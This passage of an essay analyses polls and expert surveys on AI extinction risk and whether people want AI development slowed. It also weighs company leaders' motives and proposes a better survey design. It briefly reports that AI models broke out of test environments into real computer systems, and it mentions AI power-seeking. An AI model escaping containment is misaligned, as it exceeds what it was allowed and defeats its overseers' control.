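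A slowdown that applies equally to everyone tends to keep the leader in front. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He is arguing that caution need not hurt companies commercially, but the same point might make an outsider suspect his motives.

Money alone is a poor explanation, though. Amodei would die in an extinction along with everyone else, and another billion dollars makes little difference to someone who is already very rich. He says Anthropic's co-founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Haggstrom thinks glory and ambition probably drive Amodei more than profit does. Those motives could lead even a sincere person who gives away his wealth to overestimate how much safer the world is with him in charge.

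Amodei accepts part of this criticism. In a January essay, he listed AI companies among the dangers and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say. Quartz criticized the essay as a warning from "a podium built out of venture capital".

The companies have taken some steps that go against their immediate interests. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their tests in the summer, after models broke out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Anthropic's offer to let evaluators work inside the company could also embarrass it. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for this, but Karpf replies that they are effective only because the government can punish a bank. Amodei does want governments to require other leading companies to admit evaluators, so he and Karpf disagree more about whether to trust the industry until there are rules than about whether rules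 are needed.

Most people will never own a significant share of an AI company. An engineer with stock in one and a bus driver without any face the same risk of extinction, but the engineer stands to gain more if things go well. The bus driver has less reason to accept the risk, and if he does accept it, he isn't doing so to profit from stock.

### Whether the public takes its view from developers

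Polls from late 2025 already showed clear majorities for caution, while Amodei was still calling a substantial slowdown untenable in January, so people did not get their preference for a slower pace from company leaders. The leaders moved towards the public's position, though for their own reasons.

The leaders may have had more influence on whether people believe in the danger, since few voters can judge the research. Senator Bernie Sanders used their words as evidence in September, when he said that "the very people building this technology" admit that it could threaten humanity's future. Such an admission is persuasive because it seems to go against the speaker's interests, but it is less so if fear helps sell the product by making it look powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and he had quit the company he was criticising.

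In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans thought the leaders' warnings were marketing, but only 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. At least 4% therefore thought the warnings were marketing but did not dismiss the danger, and the share could be much higher. These beliefs are compatible, because a company can use a real danger to advertise itself.

The interviews for that poll began the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. Without an earlier poll that asked the same questions, we can't tell how many people he persuaded among the 48% who wanted a pause.

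People can also draw the opposite lesson from what developers do. Some may reason that AI leaders would stop if they believed their own warnings, and so dismiss those warnings. Others may trust the leaders that the danger is real and that work should continue, and so adopt the same position. No pollster seems to have counted either group, but the second is probably small, given how few people trust AI developers.

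### What AI researchers want

AI researchers who don't run a company fall between the leaders and the public. The largest survey of them, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

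Researchers in the survey also chose which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption makes the question better than those in most public polls, because it removes the worry that a rival would pull ahead.

| Preferred pace of AI progress, 2023 | Share of researchers |
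| --- | --- |
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

About 65% of researchers therefore preferred the current speed or a faster one. On another question, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. These shares add up to 123%, so at least 23% of researchers must have held both views. If the answers were unrelated, about 38% did. Not everyone received every question, so these are estimates for the whole group. Even the lower estimate is above the 10 to 20 percent of Americans who probably see the danger and want development to continue.

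Grace and colleagues found that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all researchers therefore held both views. They had not necessarily decided that the risk was worth taking. The "current speed" of AI progress was also much slower in 2023 than in 2026.

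A smaller survey comes closer to showing how researchers' beliefs about risk relate to the pace they want. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They could answer never, eventually but not soon, soon, or as fast as possible. They also rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Here are the average ratings for four of them:

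| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Such AI is too far away to worry about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Experts who wanted such AI sooner tended to see less danger in it. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who wanted it never to be built rated it 1.8. Many experts who favour speed therefore seem to doubt the danger rather than accept it, which is also true of the public.

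People who agree with a general statement of concern may still have these doubts. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and the sample included about 10 safety researchers and 18 people from industry. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the differences between the groups are rough estimates.

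Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety. Among all the experts, 63% had either never heard of or knew only the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and seek power. Some experts may therefore resemble the many voters who have never considered the danger. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so teaching the same ideas to people who don't worry might not change their minds.

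## What surveys can and cannot show about mixed views

Surveys can show that many people worry about AI and that few want it developed faster. They are much worse at showing that a particular person has accepted a risk of extinction. To show that, a pollster needs to know what the person meant by their answers about risk and policy, whether they would stand by both answers together, and what their reasons are. A pollster who gets any of these wrong can count people as accepting the risk when they don't, or miss people who do.

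### What people mean by a risk

In April 2023, YouGov and the research institute Rethink Priorities asked Americans about extinction from AI in several ways. Depending on the question, between 4% and 46% seemed to take the danger seriously:

| Question, April 2023 | Share of Americans |
| --- | --- |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% |
| AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race, with no time limit (YouGov) | 44% |
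| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years (Rethink Priorities) | 22% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years (Rethink Priorities) | 9% |
| AI the most likely cause of human extinction (Rethink Priorities) | 4% |

These figures are too old to describe opinion today, but opinion can't have changed this much within a month. Most of the difference must come from the questions. When a question sets no time limit, someone thinking of the year 3000 can truthfully call extinction somewhat likely. The 4% is low because people could pick only one cause, and 42% picked nuclear war.

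The word "concerned" is especially ambiguous. Rethink Priorities points out that people may use it to mean that they think extinction is likely, that they think it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it.

People also express more concern once a pollster names a cause. Before naming any, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same interview, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. So at least 23% said they were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons but hadn't said so about extinction in general. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes on the list, including an alien invasion. They make up more than a fifth of the 46% who were concerned about AI, and some may simply be anxious about everything.

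Yes-or-no questions don't show how large people think a risk is. According to Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 25% of Australians believed AI presents a risk of human extinction within twenty years, up from 20% in 2023. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably give either answer.

Pollsters can ask for a percentage instead, but the results are easy to report in a misleading way. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that the average answer was 26%, the median 15% and the most common answer about 1%. A newspaper could accurately have reported either that the average American saw a one-in-four chance of extinction or that the most common view was that it almost certainly wouldn't happen.

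Suppose ten people put the risk of extinction at 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 25, 40, 60 and 98%. The average is 26%, the median is 15% and the most common answer is 1%. The average is higher than the median because a few people gave very high answers. Nine of the ten give at least 1%, six give at least 10%, and two think extinction is more likely than not. Any of these groups could count as the people who "see a real risk", so a pollster who reports how many of them want AI built should also report the threshold used.

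People who call extinction "not at all likely" may still think it is possible. Rethink Priorities' April survey offered verbal answers, and an estimated 66% of Americans would have chosen "not at all likely". In June, only about 13% would have put the chance at exactly zero. The June question covered a longer period, which explains part of the gap. But many people who choose "not at all likely" probably have a small number in mind, such as 1%, which can still be a real risk.

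Even experts can find such questions too vague to answer well. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the large survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace led and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", that its questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen or make clear what the imagined AI could do. Respondents have to fill in those details, so two people who both answer 5% may be picturing quite different disasters.

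### What people mean by a policy

Someone who does not support a pause does not necessarily want AI built. They may want slower development without a halt, doubt that a pause would work, or have no opinion.

To test how much the wording matters, YouGov randomly divided 1,000 US citizens into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The first group read no arguments. The second read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". The third also read the critics' reply that the leaders overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits. An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults had used the leaders' arguments alone, and Rethink Priorities later wrote its own version of the question.

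| Poll and wording, April 2023 | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, first poll, leaders' arguments only | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll, leaders' arguments only | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll, both sides | 60% | 20% |
| YouGov, second poll, no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, both sides | 51% | 25% |

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But each group had only about 333 people, so a difference between two groups of less than seven or eight percentage points could plausibly be due to chance. The experiment rules out a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a five-point effect.

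Support for the pause was 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, although both used the same wording and gave only the leaders' arguments. That gap is larger than the differences among the three versions of the question. YouGov ran the first poll shortly after the leaders published their letter and asked its questions in a different order. Either the timing or the question order could have changed support by more than the wording did.

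Rethink Priorities suggests that its own figure was lower because its question was worded more neutrally, mentioning only "some" technology leaders on each side. Respondents could also say they were neutral, and 20% did. Among those who took a side, 67% supported a pause, compared with 75% for YouGov's two-sided version.

Opposing a six-month pause does not necessarily mean wanting AI built. The share of opponents nearly doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, but many of them may object only to this particular pause. Six months is too short to remove a danger of extinction, so even someone who badly wants AI slowed could think the pause pointless.

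How a survey describes AI can affect answers even more than the policy it asks about. A Monmouth University poll in January 2023 described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. Opinion probably didn't change that much in three months. The Rethink Priorities question offered more gradations, so people who leaned slightly towards good could say so, while many in the Monmouth poll chose "equal".

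Americans also react differently to closely related kinds of AI. *my hobby running deranged surveys*, an account of one enthusiast's online polls, reports that 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea and 75% a bad one, while 12% favoured building AI that improves itself and 69% opposed it. The higher support for self-improving AI is odd, because researchers expect self-improvement to be one of the main routes to superintelligence. A commenter on the post guesses that the extra supporters answered intuitively. Each poll had only a few hundred respondents, so chance may explain part of the difference.

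Survey answers that disagree with a warning can also be misleading. When Rethink Priorities asked about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, 26% of Americans disagreed with it. But some who explained their answers in a later survey objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities notes that such people might still support action to reduce the risk.

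### Agreement, order and sponsors

Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out. In an American experiment published by the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in 1981, about 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions were. About 57% of another group agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. A person with this habit would agree both that AI could destroy humanity and that companies should go on developing it, and so would seem to accept the risk.

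Pollsters can check for agreement bias by asking about opposite statements. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) did so for AI that might have experiences of its own, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The public's average was −0.47 for the statement that governments should encourage such AI and +0.30 for the statement that they should discourage it. The averages were −0.35 for the statement that developers should actively try to build it and +0.37 for the statement that they should actively try to avoid building it. Agreement bias would have raised both averages in each pair, but they roughly cancel out, so the bias was small in that survey. The AI researchers disagreed that governments should encourage such AI (−0.22) and that they should discourage it (−0.53), probably because many of them wanted governments to do neither.

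The order of questions can change answers because people like to be consistent. In 1948, American pollsters asked whether the United States should let communist reporters come in and send back the news as they saw it. When that question came first, 36% said yes, compared with 73% when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should let American reporters do the same. In a survey about AI, some people asked first about extinction may then feel that they ought to choose a pause, while some asked first about cures for cancer may feel bound to play the danger down.

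YouGov found no such effect on concern about extinction. Only its first poll asked about extinction after a question that mentioned "profound risks", but concern was 46% in both polls. The second poll also let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. Because the polls differed in several ways, two effects could have cancelled each other out. Neither poll tested whether a question about extinction changes what people say about policy.

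A non-attitude is an answer made up on the spot by someone with no settled opinion. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the "Public Affairs Act" of 1975, which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. People have heard much more about AI since 2023, but hardly anyone has had to decide how much risk of extinction to accept. After its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities worried that it might be collecting "pseudo-opinions" and turned to qualitative research to find out how people thought about the questions.

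Survey sponsors choose which questions to ask, what to tell people beforehand and which results to publish. Bryson Gillette ran a survey for the Future of Life Institute in 2025. Before asking about superhuman AI, it told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. It also told them that many researchers thought AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks. The first statement is balanced, but the second may have alarmed people who had expected slow progress. Nobody has measured its effect, since every respondent read it.

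When the same survey asked whether the potential extinction of humanity was a good or bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, 66% called it good and 23% called it bad. The 23% might think extinction is not worth stopping for, but more probably many of them meant that extinction itself is bad. Between 22% and 24% chose "bad" for each of the six risks listed, from concentrated power to loss of control, and it would be strange if people cared equally little about all six. Confusion about the wording could also explain why only 48% of those who knew least about AI called extinction a good reason, compared with 79% of those who knew most.

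### When the same people answer both questions

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same 400 US voters about both risk and pace. The anonymised data are public, so anyone could make the missing crosstab of the two sets of answers.

Counting the voters who both see the danger and want AI to continue would have its own problems. The question about pace was "what should we do about risks from advanced AI?", which assumes there are risks to address and probably nudges people towards caution. And if 14% of the voters turned out to hold both views, that would be only 56 people, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

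In April 2023, Rethink Priorities did examine how each person's answers were related. People who gave extinction within 50 years a higher probability were more likely to support a pause, and those who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. This supports the earlier assumption that fear makes people less willing to let AI continue, but it doesn't show by how much, so it can't narrow the estimate that 10 to 20 percent of Americans would give both answers.

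### Careless answers in small groups

Some people click through online surveys without reading them, often because they are paid for each survey they finish. In a 2020 study of more than 60,000 interviews, the Pew Research Center found that 4% to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources, where people volunteer to answer surveys, gave bogus answers. In panels recruited from randomly selected home addresses, about 1% did. In a later Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

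Careless respondents hardly affect the size of a large majority, but they can make up much of a small group. Suppose 1,000 people take a survey and 40 of them answer at random. If one question asks whether extinction is likely or unlikely, about 20 of the 40 will say it is likely. If another asks whether AI should speed up, slow down or keep its present pace, about a third of those 20 will choose speeding up. About seven people, or 0.7% of the sample, will then seem to believe in the danger and want AI to go faster, even though their answers don't reflect their views.

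In a March 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research (2026), only 2% of Americans said AI was moving too slowly. If a survey found that 2% of people held both views, the seven careless respondents would be a third of them. The table shows how the problem depends on the number of careless people and the size of the group:

| Share answering at random | False overlap | Part of a measured 2% | Part of a measured 14% |
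| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2% | 8% | 1% |
| 4% | 0.7% | 33% | 5% |
| 7% | 1.2% | 58% | 8% |

Careless answers could therefore badly distort an estimate of how many people hold the strong form of the stance, while barely changing an estimate for the weak form. They probably skew results more than random answers would, because Pew found that bogus respondents leaned towards positive answers. If 80% of the careless 4% called extinction likely and half of those chose to speed up, that group would make up 1.6% of the sample, or four fifths of the 2% measured as holding the strong form.

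Researchers usually try to remove bogus respondents. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities started with 2,503 respondents and excluded 96, or about 4%, who did not consent, did not finish or failed attention checks. Attention checks catch only some bogus respondents. In Pew's study, 84% of them passed a question designed to trap people who weren't reading.

People with no settled opinion could produce a larger error than people who click at random, because there are far more of them. If a third of the sample answered as arbitrarily as random clickers do, 5.6% of the sample would falsely appear to hold both views, which is two fifths of a measured 14%. This is an extreme case, because people without a firm opinion still have leanings. But arbitrary answers of any kind weaken the measured link between fear and policy views, so they tend to inflate the share of people who appear to hold both.

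Estimates for small groups also have large margins of error. In a sample of 1,000, a group of 2% is 20 people, and its true share of the population could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. If half of the 20 said they wanted AI for its medical benefits, the true figure for the whole group could be from 28% to 72%.

Pollsters count some respondents more heavily to make the sample match the population, and this weighting further reduces the precision of the results. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a "design effect" of 1.68 for its survey of 1,330 adults, so the results are about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 790. A group of 2% in that survey would be 27 people, equivalent to about 16 in a simple random sample, and the margin of error on their reasons would be about 25 points.

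### Asking people to make the trade

Pollsters can ask people directly how much risk they would accept for a given benefit, instead of combining answers to two separate questions. Very few have done this. The best example is an Australian survey of 933 people, described in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

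By Bostrom's arithmetic, 20 extra years of life would justify a risk of extinction of up to 33%, before counting any benefit for the climate. Half of the Australians refused a 1% risk. Those who refused may care about future generations, think nobody has the right to risk other people's lives, or dislike any deal that could end in disaster.

The other half did not refuse, though some of them may have been unsure. If most of them would take a 1% risk, the "build it anyway" stance is much more common at that level of risk than the 10 to 20 percent estimated for Americans. The two figures are hard to compare, since a catastrophe need not mean extinction and the Australian question included a promise of large benefits. A respondent who accepts a 1% risk might still refuse a 10% one.

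The survey also shows why a general demand for safety is a poor guide to how much risk people would take. Noetel reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. A 1% risk is 300,000 times as high. If half refused that risk, at least 44% of respondents must have asked for airliner-level safety without refusing a 1% risk. Many of them probably hadn't compared the two answers.

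People agreed more about waiting. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the 10-year delay would prevent 360 million expected deaths (4.5% of eight billion). About 620 million people would die of other causes in that time, so someone who thought AI would save most of them might prefer not to wait. As Noetel describes it, the question did not mention those deaths. Some of those who chose the delay would presumably still want AI built afterwards at the remaining 0.5% risk, which means 40 million expected deaths.

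In a discussion of the previous year's results, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, one of the Australian researchers had already written that he didn't know whether people would have answered differently if the survey had told them what they would lose by putting safety first.

Direct questions also have a weakness, because people may say no when they doubt the benefit rather than object to the risk. Someone who doesn't believe that AI could add 20 years to her life has no reason to accept any risk for it. A commenter on *my hobby running deranged surveys* describes acquaintances who cannot say yes to a scenario they consider impossible, even if they would like it to happen. Some answers in the polls are puzzling. Only 51% thought the world would be better if robots did all unwanted work and everyone lived well, and support fell to 38% when magic provided the goods instead. Yet 66%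 would choose to live forever in perfect health, so people don't reject every impossible offer. That result suggests that the benefit central to Bostrom's argument is popular, even though very few people in the same series of polls wanted superintelligence.

### Finding out why

A crosstab can show that 14% of people see the danger and want AI development to continue, but it puts them all in the same cell, so it doesn't show why they gave both answers. They may want longer lives, fear China, expect AI to be built whatever anyone does, or have forgotten their first answer by the time they gave the second.

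Pollsters can ask people to explain their views. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the US polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults open-ended questions in March and April 2026, then transcribed their spoken answers and sorted them into categories. The largest group, 33%, was "concerned but mixed". Its most common worries were a lack of regulation, lost jobs and misinformation, so the result is not evidence that a third of Americans accept a risk of extinction.

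The individual answers are more useful. A 28-year-old man in New Jersey told Slingshot Strategies that AI was really helpful but could be very dangerous, and that he was "here for it now" but didn't know how much longer he could support it. An ordinary poll would have counted him as a supporter, but he might withdraw his support if he thought the danger was growing.

Some questions were leading. One quoted Elon Musk's warning that AI is a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and then asked whether people trusted him to manage it. Several respondents pointed out, unprompted, that he was warning about AI while building it. So some people notice the conflict between those two positions when someone else holds them. Since the pollsters never asked whether AI should be built despite that risk, the recordings can't show how many people would want to build it anyway, as he does.

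The recordings also show how much an example can change an answer. People leaned against AI in war when asked about it generally, but a plurality approved when the next question described the US military using AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran. Slingshot Strategies thinks people were distinguishing between AI that analyses data and AI that makes decisions. Someone who opposes superintelligence in the abstract might likewise approve of a particular system that cures a disease.

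People's explanations aren't always their real reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice. Similarly, a voter who has never thought about extinction can easily give an interviewer a respectable reason for wanting AI.

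Another approach is to measure how views change when people learn more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave the talk, based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

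Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and their average from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (61%) did not change their answer, 29 raised it, and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

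These people were far from typical. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about how AI might kill everyone, and 93% agreed beforehand that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% who agreed with the same statement in a 2023 national poll. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have raised their estimates because they felt the speaker expected it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. One of them was the speaker, so he had an interest in the result.

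The Harvard survey can't show whether people accept the risk, because it had no question about whether AI should be built. Its lowest answer, "under 5%", also groups people who think extinction is impossible with people who put the chance at 3%. The method could still be useful if that question were added. If people became less willing to see AI built as they raised their estimates of the danger, their earlier support must have depended partly on thinking the risk was small. People who raised their estimates and still wanted AI built would be much more likely to be accepting the risk.

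### A study that could settle more

A better study would put all the necessary questions to the same people. It could go like this:

1. Ask each person for the percentage chance that AI will kill all humans by 2100, and let them say that they don't know.
2. Ask whether they would prefer that the whole world build superintelligence or not build it, and whether they would wait until it was safe.
3. Repeat their first answer to them without adding an argument, and ask whether they want to change either answer.
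4. Give them an imaginary choice in which the chance of extinction, the benefits and the alternative vary at random.
5. Ask them to explain their choice in their own words.
6. Interview them again a few weeks later.

Half of the sample should get the policy question before the risk question, so researchers can measure the effect of the order. In the imaginary choice, the chance of extinction could be 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 30%. The benefit could be much higher incomes, 20 more years of life or an end to ageing. The alternative could be a world where inspectors make sure nobody builds superintelligence, a world where a rival country builds it, or a ten-year delay that makes it safer.

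Naming the alternative is important because people otherwise imagine their own. One person who refuses a halt may picture China taking over, while another pictures her children dying of diseases that AI could have cured. Random variation would also let researchers learn what affects people's choices without relying on their explanations:

| Possible reason for wanting AI built | What researchers would expect to see |
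| --- | --- |
| Longer lives | Much more support when AI would end ageing than when it would only raise incomes |
| Fear of a rival | Support falls sharply when inspectors can stop every country |
| Resignation | Support falls when people learn that their choice would settle the matter |
| Little weight on future generations | Nearly the same answer whether AI might kill 80% of people or everyone |
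| Never having weighed the risk | People change an answer after the reminder, or give a different one weeks later |

Researchers can test some of these reasons only if they add a version in which 80% of people die and tell some respondents that their choice would decide what happens. They should also ask whether respondents believed the scenario, because someone who is told the risk is 10% but thinks it is zero has not accepted a 10% risk by saying yes.

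The second interview would remove most of the careless answers. In the earlier example, with two possible answers about risk and three about pace, someone who clicks at random and happens to give both answers the first time has only a one-in-six chance of doing so again. The false overlap would shrink from 0.7% to about 0.1%. Some people will change their answers because they have changed their minds, perhaps because of the news, so researchers should ask them why before leaving them out.

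In a survey of 5,000 people with Annenberg's design effect, a group of 14% would be 700 people, and the margin of error on their reasons would be about 5 percentage points. A group of 2% would be 100 people, with a margin of about 13 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 32,000 interviews. That would be expensive but conceivable, since YouGov asked 20,810 people three questions about AI in 2023.
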